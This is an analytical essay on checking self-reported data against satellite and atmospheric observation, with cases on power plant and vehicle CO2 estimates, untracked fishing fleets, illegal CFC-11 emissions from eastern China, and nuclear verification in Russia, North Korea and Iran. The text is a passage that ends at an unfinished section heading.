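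Stack data still have errors. *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (Gurney, Huang and Coltin, 2016) reported bias in the federal figures. Vulcan, the database that Kevin Gurney's group at Northern Arizona University builds from these records, has a 95 per cent error range of −19.5 to +10.4 per cent for power stations in 2019.

Gurney's group has used Vulcan to test Climate TRACE twice. The first test, *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, found wide scatter among Climate TRACE's 65 satellite-based estimates and a large average shortfall among its 1,726 others. It divides each difference by the average of the two estimates, not by Vulcan's figure, so the average difference of −50 per cent for the 1,726 stations corresponds to an estimate 40 per cent below Vulcan's.

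Climate TRACE's estimates for the 1,726 stations differed from Vulcan's by a total of 175 million tonnes of carbon, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. Many of these differences cancelled out, so the combined totals differed by only 37 million tonnes, or 13 per cent of Vulcan's 283 million. Nearly a third of the gas-fired stations ran at about 2 per cent of capacity, but Climate TRACE assumed a national average of 33 per cent, which alone overstates such a station's emissions about sixteenfold.

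These large errors are poor evidence against remote sensing, since no satellite had measured how hard those stations were running. The satellite-based estimates, which covered 65 stations, were closer to Vulcan's. Their total was about 6 per cent lower. Most of the individual estimates still differed from Vulcan's figure by more than 20 per cent, but 43 per cent were within that range, compared with 9 per cent of the estimates for the other stations.

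The second comparison found an error that did not cancel out. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) examined road traffic in 260 US urban areas. For 2021, Climate TRACE estimated 113 million tonnes of carbon and Vulcan 233 million. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* gives the difference as 70 per cent, again using the average of the two estimates as the base. Climate TRACE's total was about 51 per cent lower than Vulcan's.

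Across the 260 areas, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this is expected, because any sensible method will find more traffic in Los Angeles than in a small town. But it also suggests a shared error that averaging over more cities would not have revealed, since the estimates for almost every city were too low by a similar proportion.

Gurney and colleagues traced the error to particular steps in the calculation:

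1. Climate TRACE's models estimated traffic from satellite images. Before any adjustment, total distance driven was only 12 per cent above the Vulcan-based figure.
2. Climate TRACE then multiplied the traffic by 0.3255, to match national emissions in a global database called EDGAR. That left it 64 per cent below the Vulcan-based figure.
3. It assumed that cars travel 20.9 miles on a gallon of fuel, against a median of about 27 in Vulcan. This raised the emissions again and offset part of the shortfall.

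An earlier version without the 0.3255 adjustment erred in the other direction, with a total 77 per cent above Vulcan's for a different set of urban areas. So the images were not the main source of the error in the newer version. But the close match on traffic is weaker evidence for the images than it seems, because Climate TRACE trained its models on US traffic counts and Gurney's group also used traffic counts to build its comparison figure.

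Vulcan is also an estimate. Its road data start from an EPA model that uses information from states and local agencies, and Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that Vulcan is not ground truth. It has some independent support. Their emissions figures differed by 0.13 per cent on average from estimates based on 810 roadside traffic counters, and Vulcan's total for all US fossil fuel carbon dioxide came within 1.4 per cent of an estimate from radiocarbon in the atmosphere. The power station paper discloses that Gurney owns equity in a company that distributes Vulcan.

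Climate TRACE's use of uniform methods is reasonable, because most countries lack records comparable to the American ones. Gurney and colleagues accept that worldwide coverage forces it to rely on a few inputs. They recommend a mosaic, in which Climate TRACE would use detailed national data where they exist and its global method elsewhere. They also say that Climate TRACE did not respond to repeated questions about its documentation.

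Errors of this kind become harder to find if reporting ends. Taft (2025), in *EPA Ends Greenhouse Gas Data Collection*, quotes Joseph Goffman, a former head of the EPA's air office, on the agency's plan to stop collecting companies' greenhouse gas reports. He thought others could approximate the system in time but not fully replace it.

### Combining the two figures

A regulator that has both a report and an observation can combine them. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, the standard method is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each estimate in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The more precise estimate counts for more, and the combined figure has a smaller random error than either one alone.

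The factory reports 1,750 tonnes, with a scatter of 90 tonnes, and the satellite estimate is 2,600, with a scatter of 300. Weighting the two by precision gives the report 92 per cent of the weight and produces a combined figure of about 1,820 tonnes. If the report is in fact 40 per cent too low, the true figure is about 2,900 tonnes, and the combined figure is further from it than the satellite estimate alone, because the weighting accounts for scatter but not for bias.

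A regulator can catch some of these cases by checking whether the figures are compatible before averaging them. These two differ by 850 tonnes. If both were unbiased, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so at least one probably has a bias that its stated error doesn't include.

One remedy is to weight by mean squared error instead of variance. If metered inspections at similar factories show that reports are typically off by 700 tonnes, the regulator adds that to the report's error. This lowers the report's weight to about 15 per cent and raises the combined figure to about 2,470 tonnes. The inspected sites should be chosen at random, because letting companies choose them would bias the correction too.

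The two sources may also share errors, for example when a model was trained on operators' own reports. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

Inverse-variance weighting is especially misleading when the reporter gains from a particular figure being believed. A company that invents a figure and repeats it every year shows no scatter, so a regulator who judges precision by consistency will give the company's figure nearly all the weight. In the example above, each 100 tonnes that the factory leaves out of its report lowers the official figure by 92 tonnes. Reporters can also get around a fixed correction. If the regulator assumes that reports are 40 per cent too low and divides them all by 0.6, a factory that wants an official figure of 1,750 tonnes can report 1,050.

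With many sites, a regulator can set the total from observation and use the reports to divide it among the sites. In the example of 1,000 factories that all under-report by 40 per cent, the regulator would raise every report by about 67 per cent to match the satellite total. This cuts the typical error at a single factory from 40 per cent to about 8, lower than either source could achieve alone.

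Raising every report by the same percentage to match the observed total works only if the bias is similar everywhere. If half the factories report accurately and half report only 20 per cent of their emissions, the reported industry total is 40 per cent too low. Raising every report by 67 per cent would correct the total, but it would overstate the accurate factories' emissions by 67 per cent and leave the others' figures at a third of their true emissions. A company could also still gain by halving its report, since that would halve its own share but barely change the industry total.

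The methane evidence suggests that uneven bias is common, because a few malfunctioning sites account for so much of the gap. Adjusting every report upwards would overstate emissions from well-run sites. A regulator could instead accept the reports for routine emissions and add the large leaks that aircraft or satellites find. It would need to know how long each leak lasted and make sure that the operator had not already counted it.

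## Coverage: what reports omit and what sensors miss

Adding observed leaks to reported emissions still leaves out every site that neither files a report nor shows up in an image. The more the gaps in the two sources overlap, the more activity the total misses.

### Two sets of gaps

A reporting rule yields data only from the parties that it covers and that obey it. Some operators never file because they don't know the rule applies to them, and others because they have something to hide. An auditor who checks the filed reports will find neither group. Rules also exempt small sites because filing would cost too much relative to their emissions. Suppose a rule covers 50 large sites that each emit 200 tonnes of methane a year and exempts 1,000 small ones that each emit 6 tonnes. Even perfectly accurate reports would cover only 10,000 of the 16,000 tonnes emitted each year.

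Exemptions can outlast the reasons for them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, phased out ozone-depleting chemicals but exempted those used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Its negotiators believed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape and that production would fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research that estimates that about 3.6 per cent escapes. Countries' reported feedstock use also rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed constant and only 0.5 per cent had escaped.

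Satellites miss sources that are small, brief, indoors or under cloud, and they can also have seasonal gaps. Instruments that rely on sunlight get no readings in polar winter, and Parson and colleagues point out that such conditions consistently limit observation in certain regions and seasons. A gas plant in the far north may go unobserved for months at the same time every year, and more passes in summer would not reveal what it emits in winter.

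| Activity | Operator's report | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Large outdoor site whose owner never files | Missing | Usually detectable |
| Activity inside a building | Covered | Not detectable |
| Release at night | Covered if the operator records it | Not detectable by instruments that need sunlight |
| Leak that nobody on site has noticed | Missing | Detectable if it is large and a pass coincides with it |
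| Small site below the reporting threshold | Missing | Usually below the detection limit |

Small exempt sites tend to be missing from both company reports and satellite data. Suppose reports cover 70 per cent of an industry's emissions and satellites detect 40 per cent. If the satellites detect only large plants that also file reports, the combined coverage is still 70 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent if satellites are equally likely to detect reported and unreported emissions, and to 100 per cent if they detect everything the reports leave out. To work out the combined coverage, a regulator therefore needs to know which sources each method covers as well as the two percentages.

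### Fishing vessels that do not broadcast

Many ships report their own positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), a safety system in which a radio transmitter broadcasts a vessel's identity and coordinates. Not every vessel has to carry a transmitter, since the rules vary by country, vessel size and activity. Crews can also switch the transmitter off or broadcast a false position.

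Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared these broadcasts with radar images that the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites took between 2017 and 2021. The images covered more than 15 per cent of the ocean, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. The comparison had four steps:

1. A program searched each image for pixels much brighter than the surrounding water, because ships reflect radar more strongly than a flat sea does.
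2. A neural network discarded false detections and estimated the length of each vessel.
3. The researchers used 53 billion AIS messages to work out where each broadcasting vessel probably was when the satellite passed, and matched those positions to the detections.
4. Another network classified each vessel as fishing or non-fishing from its length and its surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the distance to port.

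Between 72 and 76 per cent of the industrial fishing vessels matched no public broadcast, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. On average the researchers detected about 63,300 vessels of all kinds at any given moment, and roughly 30,000 of them were not publicly tracked.

The missing vessels also distorted maps of fishing. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia accounted for 70 per cent of the fishing vessels in the radar images. From 2017 to 2019, the densest fishing in the world was off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, in an area that nobody had mapped before. Fishing there peaked each May, when China suspends fishing in its own waters.

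Vessels that are not publicly tracked may be operating legally. Some have no duty to broadcast. Some report to a fisheries authority through a separate system whose data are not public, and others broadcast but sail where satellites receive AIS signals poorly. An authority with access to the private data could rule out the vessels that comply and investigate the rest. Location can also narrow the search. Paolo and colleagues found an average of more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park.

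False detections probably have little effect on the result. The researchers looked at waters with very little traffic and good AIS reception, and counted every detection without a broadcast as an error. Even this pessimistic method put false detections at only about 2 per cent of the data. Telling fishing vessels from others is less certain. The range of 72 to 76 per cent comes from varying the assumed mix of vessel types, so it leaves out other errors. The classifier was also trained on vessels that carry AIS, and Paolo and colleagues expect it to mistake some fishing vessels for other types in places such as Southeast Asia, where almost no vessels broadcast.

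The radar also missed vessels, especially small ones. It detected more than 95 per cent of vessels over 50 metres long, around 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, and about 60 per cent of those between 15 and 20, but missed most vessels under 15 metres. The researchers excluded the first kilometre from shore, where rocks can resemble boats, and Sentinel-1 does not image most of the open ocean. Many industrial fishing vessels are between 10 and 20 metres long, so the true number is probably much higher than the number detected. Very small boats are also less likely to carry AIS, so both sources tend to miss them.

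Combining two incomplete sources can give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose 500 vessels in an area are broadcasting and radar detects 400 of them, or 80 per cent. If radar also detects 1,200 vessels that are not broadcasting, and picks up silent vessels just as reliably, there are about 1,500 silent vessels in total, of which about 300 are missing from both sources. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined AIS and radar in this way to estimate the number of vessels fishing with long drifting lines across almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Such an estimate is too low if silent vessels are harder to detect, for example because they are smaller or made of wood.

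### A banned gas that nobody reported

The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used in refrigeration and insulating foam, by 2010. According to their reports, production had been close to zero since 2006. Foam in old buildings and appliances still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink as this stock, known as the bank, ran down.

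In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found that emissions had instead gone up. They used air measurements from remote sites around the world and assumed that CFC-11 lasts an average of 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so about 1.7 per cent of it breaks down each year. Without emissions, the concentration would fall at roughly that rate. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what was breaking down. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by 0.4 per cent a year, so they were replacing about three-quarters.

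A fuller calculation put average emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

Two other observations pointed to new emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. After 2012, autumn levels of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases, in air that had passed over eastern Asia.

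Montzka and colleagues also tested explanations that involved no treaty violation. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, could have slowed the decline in its concentration. Their simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but when emissions were held constant, the simulated concentration still fell faster than the observed one. Leakage from old foam could explain the increase only if the share escaping each year had doubled over 15 years, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

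These measurements could show that global emissions had risen but gave only a rough idea of where. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jump when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland, and a model of the winds can trace those jumps back to a region. Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Hebei and Shandong. That is roughly 5,000 to 8,000 of the 13,000 tonnes a year. *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, based on air samples, estimated a similar increase from the same region of 7,000 tonnes a year, though with an uncertainty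 of 5,000 tonnes.

Air measurements could not identify the factories responsible for CFC-11 emissions in eastern China, or even the industry. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges this and notes that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal production facilities. The evidence about the industry came from a 2018 investigation on the ground by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says the investigation found widespread illegal use of the chemical by Chinese foam manufacturers.

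Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. NASA attributes much of the decline to effective monitoring and the response to the 2018 findings.

Some of the global increase remains unexplained. NASA says scientists could not locate all the emissions because the monitoring network has too few stations to trace them from every region. The amount of illegal production is even less certain. The treaty bans production, but the stations measure emissions, and most CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. Estimates of unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Foam made with this CFC-11 will keep leaking long after production has stopped, so future emissions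 will not necessarily mean that production has resumed.

### The odds of catching an intermittent source

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so a station can detect emissions long after they happen. But a methane plume disperses within hours, so a satellite has to pass while the gas is escaping to detect it.

Suppose a factory vents methane 10 per cent of the time, at random, and a satellite gets 12 clear views of it a year. That is about what a 16-day revisit gives if cloud spoils half the passes. If the factory is venting during a pass, the satellite has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance of a detection on any one pass is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, and the chance of at least one in the year is:

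1 − 0.92¹² ≈ 63 per cent

Out of 100 such factories, the satellite would miss about 37 in a given year. A perfect instrument would raise the detection rate only from about 63 to 72 per cent, because the main difficulty is having the satellite overhead at the right time. With the existing instrument, doubling the number of clear passes to 24 would raise the rate to 86 per cent, and 36 passes would raise it to 95 per cent.

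The calculation assumes that venting is unrelated to the satellite's schedule and that each pass is independent of the others. If the factory vents for the same 10 per cent of the year but in one unbroken stretch of about 36 days, at least one of the evenly spaced passes will always fall during the release, and the odds of detecting it rise to about 83 per cent. If the same total is spread over 2.4 hours every evening and the satellite always passes in the morning, the odds fall to zero.

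An operator who wants to avoid detection can create the same mismatch deliberately, because anyone can predict the orbit of a public satellite. If the factory holds back its gas whenever a satellite is due, it will not be detected, however many passes there are or however sensitive the instrument is. If the operator can predict only six of the 12 passes, there is still a 39 per cent chance that one of the other six will detect the gas. A few passes at unpredictable times can therefore be more effective than many on a published timetable.

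Operators can avoid detection of releases they schedule, such as emptying a tank before maintenance, but not of leaks they haven't noticed, such as from a hatch stuck open. A satellite may therefore keep detecting accidental releases after it has stopped detecting deliberate venting. A regulator that then treats the detected plumes as typical will underestimate the share of venting that is deliberate.

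### What a blank image means

Blank images are evidence that a site is clean only to the extent that a source there would have shown up. Suppose a regulator thinks, before looking, that a factory has a 20 per cent chance of hiding a methane source. How much 12 blank passes should change its mind depends on the kind of source:

- A large source that runs all the time would almost certainly have appeared at least once, so the probability falls to practically zero.
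- A large source that runs 10 per cent of the time would escape all 12 passes about 37 per cent of the time. The probability falls to about 8 per cent.
- A source below the detection limit would never have appeared, so the probability stays at 20 per cent.

A statement that a satellite found nothing at a site is therefore incomplete without a detection limit. It should also give the number of usable passes and how often a source would have to be active for those passes to rule it out. The 12 passes above allow a regulator to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only large sources that are active more than about 28 per cent of the time. A source that releases 3,000 kilograms an hour for 28 per cent of the year emits more than 7,000 tonnes, about four times what the example factory reports. So 12 clean images do not show that the factory's annual emissions are low.

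If cloud hid the site on 11 of a satellite's 23 passes, those 11 passes are missing data, and counting them as showing no violation would make the regulator too confident that the site complied. Data are also missing for regions with no monitoring station nearby. Finding no new CFC-11 in air from a country is evidence of compliance only if a station would have detected any new emissions.

Blank results are most useful when they test a specific claim about something that would be hard to miss. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* found almost no vessels in the waters of French Polynesia and Kiribati, in either radar images or AIS data, and concluded that there was probably no large hidden fleet there. Radar can support that conclusion even if it misses some vessels, because it is unlikely to miss every vessel in a large fleet. It cannot show that no boat was fishing illegally,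 which the owner of a protected reef might want to know.

### When the satellite or the reporting programme stops

Both sources can also stop altogether. MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure methane from oil and gas regions, launched in March 2024 and lasted 15 months. Webb (2025) reports in *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark* that it cost $88 million and had backers including the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the New Zealand government. According to Via Satellite's *MethaneSAT Loses Contact With Satellite* (2025), it was working normally when it passed over a ground station in Svalbard, Norway, at 01:44 UTC on 20 June 2025. Less than an hour later, when it was over Antarctica, its operators could not contact it.

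On 1 July 2025, MethaneSAT's operators learned that the satellite had lost power. The Environmental Defense Fund, the US non-profit behind the mission, said in *MethaneSAT Loses Contact with Satellite* that it was likely unrecoverable. The mission had collected about a year of data. A rule that depended on MethaneSAT alone would have had no figures for the second half of 2025.

Losing one of several satellites reduces coverage less drastically. Two Sentinel-1 satellites together mapped most coastal waters about every six days, until one failed in December 2021, leaving the other on a 12-day cycle. If a similar loss cut the clear passes over the venting factory from 12 a year to six, the chance of detecting the venting would drop from 63 per cent to 39 per cent.

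Budget cuts can end observation even when the instruments still work. The stations that located the CFC-11 emissions belong to a network that relies on money from NASA and several environmental agencies. Separate institutes in South Korea and Japan run the two nearest to eastern China. If both stations had closed before 2013, researchers would still have noticed the global increase but would have found it much harder to trace. Parson and colleagues list continued availability and terms of access among the limitations of satellite data, since its owner can withdraw it or raise the price.

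Reporting programmes are just as vulnerable to government decisions. The EPA's plan to stop collecting companies' greenhouse gas reports would remove the figures for thousands of sites at once. Missing reports are sometimes easier to replace than missing observations, because a company that kept its meter readings and fuel bills can still file for the missing year, while a sensor can't measure a past plume.

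Analysts can also search satellite archives for things nobody was looking for when the images were taken, whereas a report contains only what the form asked for. Paolo and colleagues reprocessed the whole Sentinel-1 archive several times as they improved their method, and could count vessels in images that were already years old.

Changing instruments can also create a false trend. The brightness of open water in Sentinel-1 images varied between the two satellites and over time, so Paolo and colleagues set separate detection thresholds for five periods. With a single threshold, the number of vessels might have appeared to rise or fall when only the images had changed. A regulator that replaces reports with satellite estimates faces the same problem. If the reports stop in December and the estimates start in January, a 30 per cent jump could come from a change at the factories or from the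 new method. Running both for a year or two would let the regulator measure the difference between them before relying on one.

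## Trust: what nuclear verification shows about declarations and satellites

A sceptical third party may have no good reason to trust evidence, even if it is accurate and complete. The third party might be a court deciding whether to fine a factory, or a neutral member of the UN Security Council deciding whether to vote for sanctions. It would want to know who collected the evidence, who can withhold it and who else can repeat the analysis. For example, a regulator's satellite measurements may be independent of the factory, but if the regulator keeps the images secret, the court would have to rely on the regulator's account of what they show.

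In nuclear arms control, states have used satellites and declarations to check one another for more than fifty years, and they have had strong motives both to cheat and to accuse others of cheating.

### Counting launchers from above

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear forces in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement capped the number of launchers for the missiles themselves. Neither provided for inspections, which the Soviet government had long rejected as spying. According to Baker, each side instead tracked the other's weapons with its satellites and, presumably, its spies.

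To protect this arrangement, both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using deliberate concealment to impede verification. Blinding or shooting down a satellite that was checking compliance therefore became a breach of the treaty. The concealment rule did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a country could keep using a shelter it had always put over building work, but it could not start covering its silos to hide them.

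The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. A silo is a large concrete shaft that takes many months to dig and never moves. A missile submarine takes years to build in a known shipyard. A spare missile, by contrast, fits in an ordinary-looking shed, and several warheads fit under one nose cone.

The rule therefore covered what satellites could see, which was only loosely related to the damage each side could do. If a country replaces single-warhead missiles in 1,000 silos with three-warhead ones, it triples the warheads in those silos without adding a launcher. Both countries added warheads this way during the 1970s, and the Interim Agreement allowed it.

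Satellites caught one serious violation of the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border. The building was impossible to hide, but the Soviet government could still dispute its purpose, saying it was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989.

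### What START and New START added

Later treaties also required declarations. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and New START, which took effect in 2011, each side told the other the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons. Baker notes that each side then checked the other's figures with satellites and on-site inspections, and used radar to track missile tests.

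START covered missiles carried on trucks, which are hard to count by satellite because they may be in a garage on one pass and in a forest on the next. American inspectors therefore lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what came out of its gate. Either side could also ask the other to park its mobile launchers in the open at a particular base, with the garage roofs slid back, so that satellites could count them. The images could then confirm or contradict the number of launchers declared for that base.

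New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every six months the two governments exchanged detailed figures for each base. In between, they notified each other when, for example, a missile moved or left the factory. Each missile had its own identification number. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

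| Question | What a satellite can show | What New START added |
|---|---|---|
| How many silos are there? | All or nearly all of them | A declared number for each base |
| How many mobile launchers? | Those outdoors during a pass | A declared number for each base, and notice of changes |
| How many missiles are in storage? | The size of the building | Number, type and identification numbers |
| Is this the missile counted last month? | Usually nothing | An identification number that inspectors could read |
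| How many warheads are on a missile? | Nothing | A declared number, which inspectors could check on a chosen missile |

To count warheads, inspectors arrived at a missile base at short notice, and their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered to protect their design, and the inspectors counted the objects under the cover. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

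Each side could carry out up to ten inspections of this kind a year. If a country had understated the number of warheads on a tenth of its missiles, inspectors who examined ten missiles chosen at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Over two years, the chance would rise to about 88 per cent. This assumes that the hosts could not remove the extra warheads between the announcement and the inspection. A satellite could not detect the discrepancy even if it photographed every silo every day, because the lids would look the same however many warheads were underneath.

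Baker, who proposes adapting such methods to the chips used for AI, found no known major failure in the verification of these three treaties. But that record would not include undetected violations, and there are few known attempts at serious cheating.

### Russia after it stopped reporting

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and ended its data exchanges and notifications, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

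American satellites could still see Russian silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields, but they could not replace the warhead figures. In its report to Congress on 2023, the State Department said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads all year. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but was highly confident there had been no large-scale activity above it.

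The size of the violation probably explains the difference in confidence. Adding one warhead to each of 50 missiles would put Russia about 3 per cent over the limit without changing how any silo looks. Doubling the total would mean opening hundreds of missiles and moving warheads out of storage under guard, which satellites and other intelligence would have a good chance of detecting. A third party could not repeat this assessment because it relied on secret evidence.

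New START expired in February 2026. Since then, neither the United States nor Russia has had to give the other figures on its strategic nuclear forces. The treaty's limits no longer apply, so an image of a Russian silo cannot reveal a breach of them. The ban on interfering with national technical means of verification, which include satellites, lapsed too.

### North Korea without inspectors

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and follows its nuclear programme through satellite images and open sources. It can still detect new buildings quickly. In November 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, reported that an extension to the older uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, had gone up between mid-September and late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) quotes him as calling the extension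 "externally complete". Satellite images of the roof cannot show whether the inside is finished.

Analysts can use a building's dimensions to estimate an enrichment plant's capacity, as they did for a newer plant at Yongbyon. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. In June 2025, Lewis and Lair, in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, used satellite images to measure a central hall about 95 metres long and 24 metres wide. It closely resembled known enrichment halls at Yongbyon and Kangson, near Pyongyang. From the spacing of centrifuges in photographs that North Korea had released of other plants, Lewis and Lair estimated that the hall could hold up to 32 cascades, which they called a worst case.

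A year later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting a plant. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the photographs showed centrifuges on two floors and that the agency thought there was room for up to 28 cascades.

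Output is much harder to establish. Lewis and Lair estimated that the Kangson plant probably has 3,936 centrifuges, in 24 cascades of 164, and could produce about 70 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. If the new plant had 28 cascades of the same size and ran continuously, it could make about 82 kilograms a year. If half the cascades were idle, it would make about 41, but the building would look much the same from above. According to Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, a Ukrainian news report, the IAEA gave no estimate of output because it could not determine the number of centrifuges in each cascade, their performance or how fully the plant was in use.

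Grossi had made a similar point in Seoul that April. Judging by the plant's external features, he expected a significant increase in North Korea's enrichment capacity, but said the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026). The same problem affects plutonium estimates. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) concluded that a reactor there had probably been running and might have produced several kilograms of plutonium, but that nobody could determine the amount without knowing more about the reactor's power.

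The best evidence about the inside of the new plant therefore comes from the North Korean government, which decided what to photograph and has reasons to look well armed. Satellite images helped the IAEA confirm where the photographs were taken, but could not show whether every centrifuge in the photographs worked.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's case is different because inspectors had measured its uranium closely before they lost access. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA inspected the country almost daily until Israel, later joined by the United States, began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June 2025.

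The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the total is based on Iran's own figures, earlier inspections and estimates from the plants' past operation. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. Grossi has said this material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

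A figure this precise depends on what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors weigh and sample the uranium, seal the containers and return regularly. If a seal is intact, the last measurement still holds. UN News (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that inspectors sealed about 440 kilograms on their last visit, but that the agency cannot confirm the uranium is still there until they return.

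Inspectors lost access in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the bombing, except a power plant still under construction. The agency stopped its work in Iran again after a second round of US and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. It has since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in September.

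Commercial satellite images have been useful for assessing damage. On 3 March the IAEA saw that strikes had damaged the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz, nine days before Iran first informed it of attacks on the site. On 29 March it could confirm severe damage to a heavy water plant that Iran said had been attacked two days earlier. Images also showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium.

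They could not show what the vehicles carried. As uranium hexafluoride, the chemical form Iran uses, the 440.9 kilograms would weigh about 650 kilograms without containers, and a single truck could move it. Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan*, a summary of press coverage, describes an image taken before the 2025 fighting that shows a truck taking 18 blue containers into one of the tunnels. The IAEA believes the containers held the uranium, and Grossi's best estimate in April 2026 was that most of Iran's stock was still at Isfahan.

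His agency's formal reports are more cautious. In its June 2026 report, the agency gives no current size, composition or location for Iran's enriched uranium, and cannot say whether enrichment has stopped. It also cannot give the number of centrifuges, because inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group that closely follows Iran's programme, complained that the report was much less detailed about the uranium's location than Grossi had been in interviews. But Grossi can offer a best guess in an interview, whereas the agency must be able to defend a formal finding to governments that may dispute it.

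In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material from peaceful use. This means that the last verified figure is now more than a year old and that no image can update it. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted any material.

Iran's declarations also revealed an enrichment plant that satellites had apparently missed. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about the new plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, writes that diplomats suspect the plant is inside the tunnels, but the agency has never visited it and does not know its exact location.

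The episode also shows why a state may not want to declare all its sites, even if it has no plans for a bomb. It may expect the declared sites to become targets. Military action followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months, according to The Business Times, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about the nuclear programme, Iran suggested that the reward could tempt inspectors into spying.

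### Secret images of Iraq, public images of China

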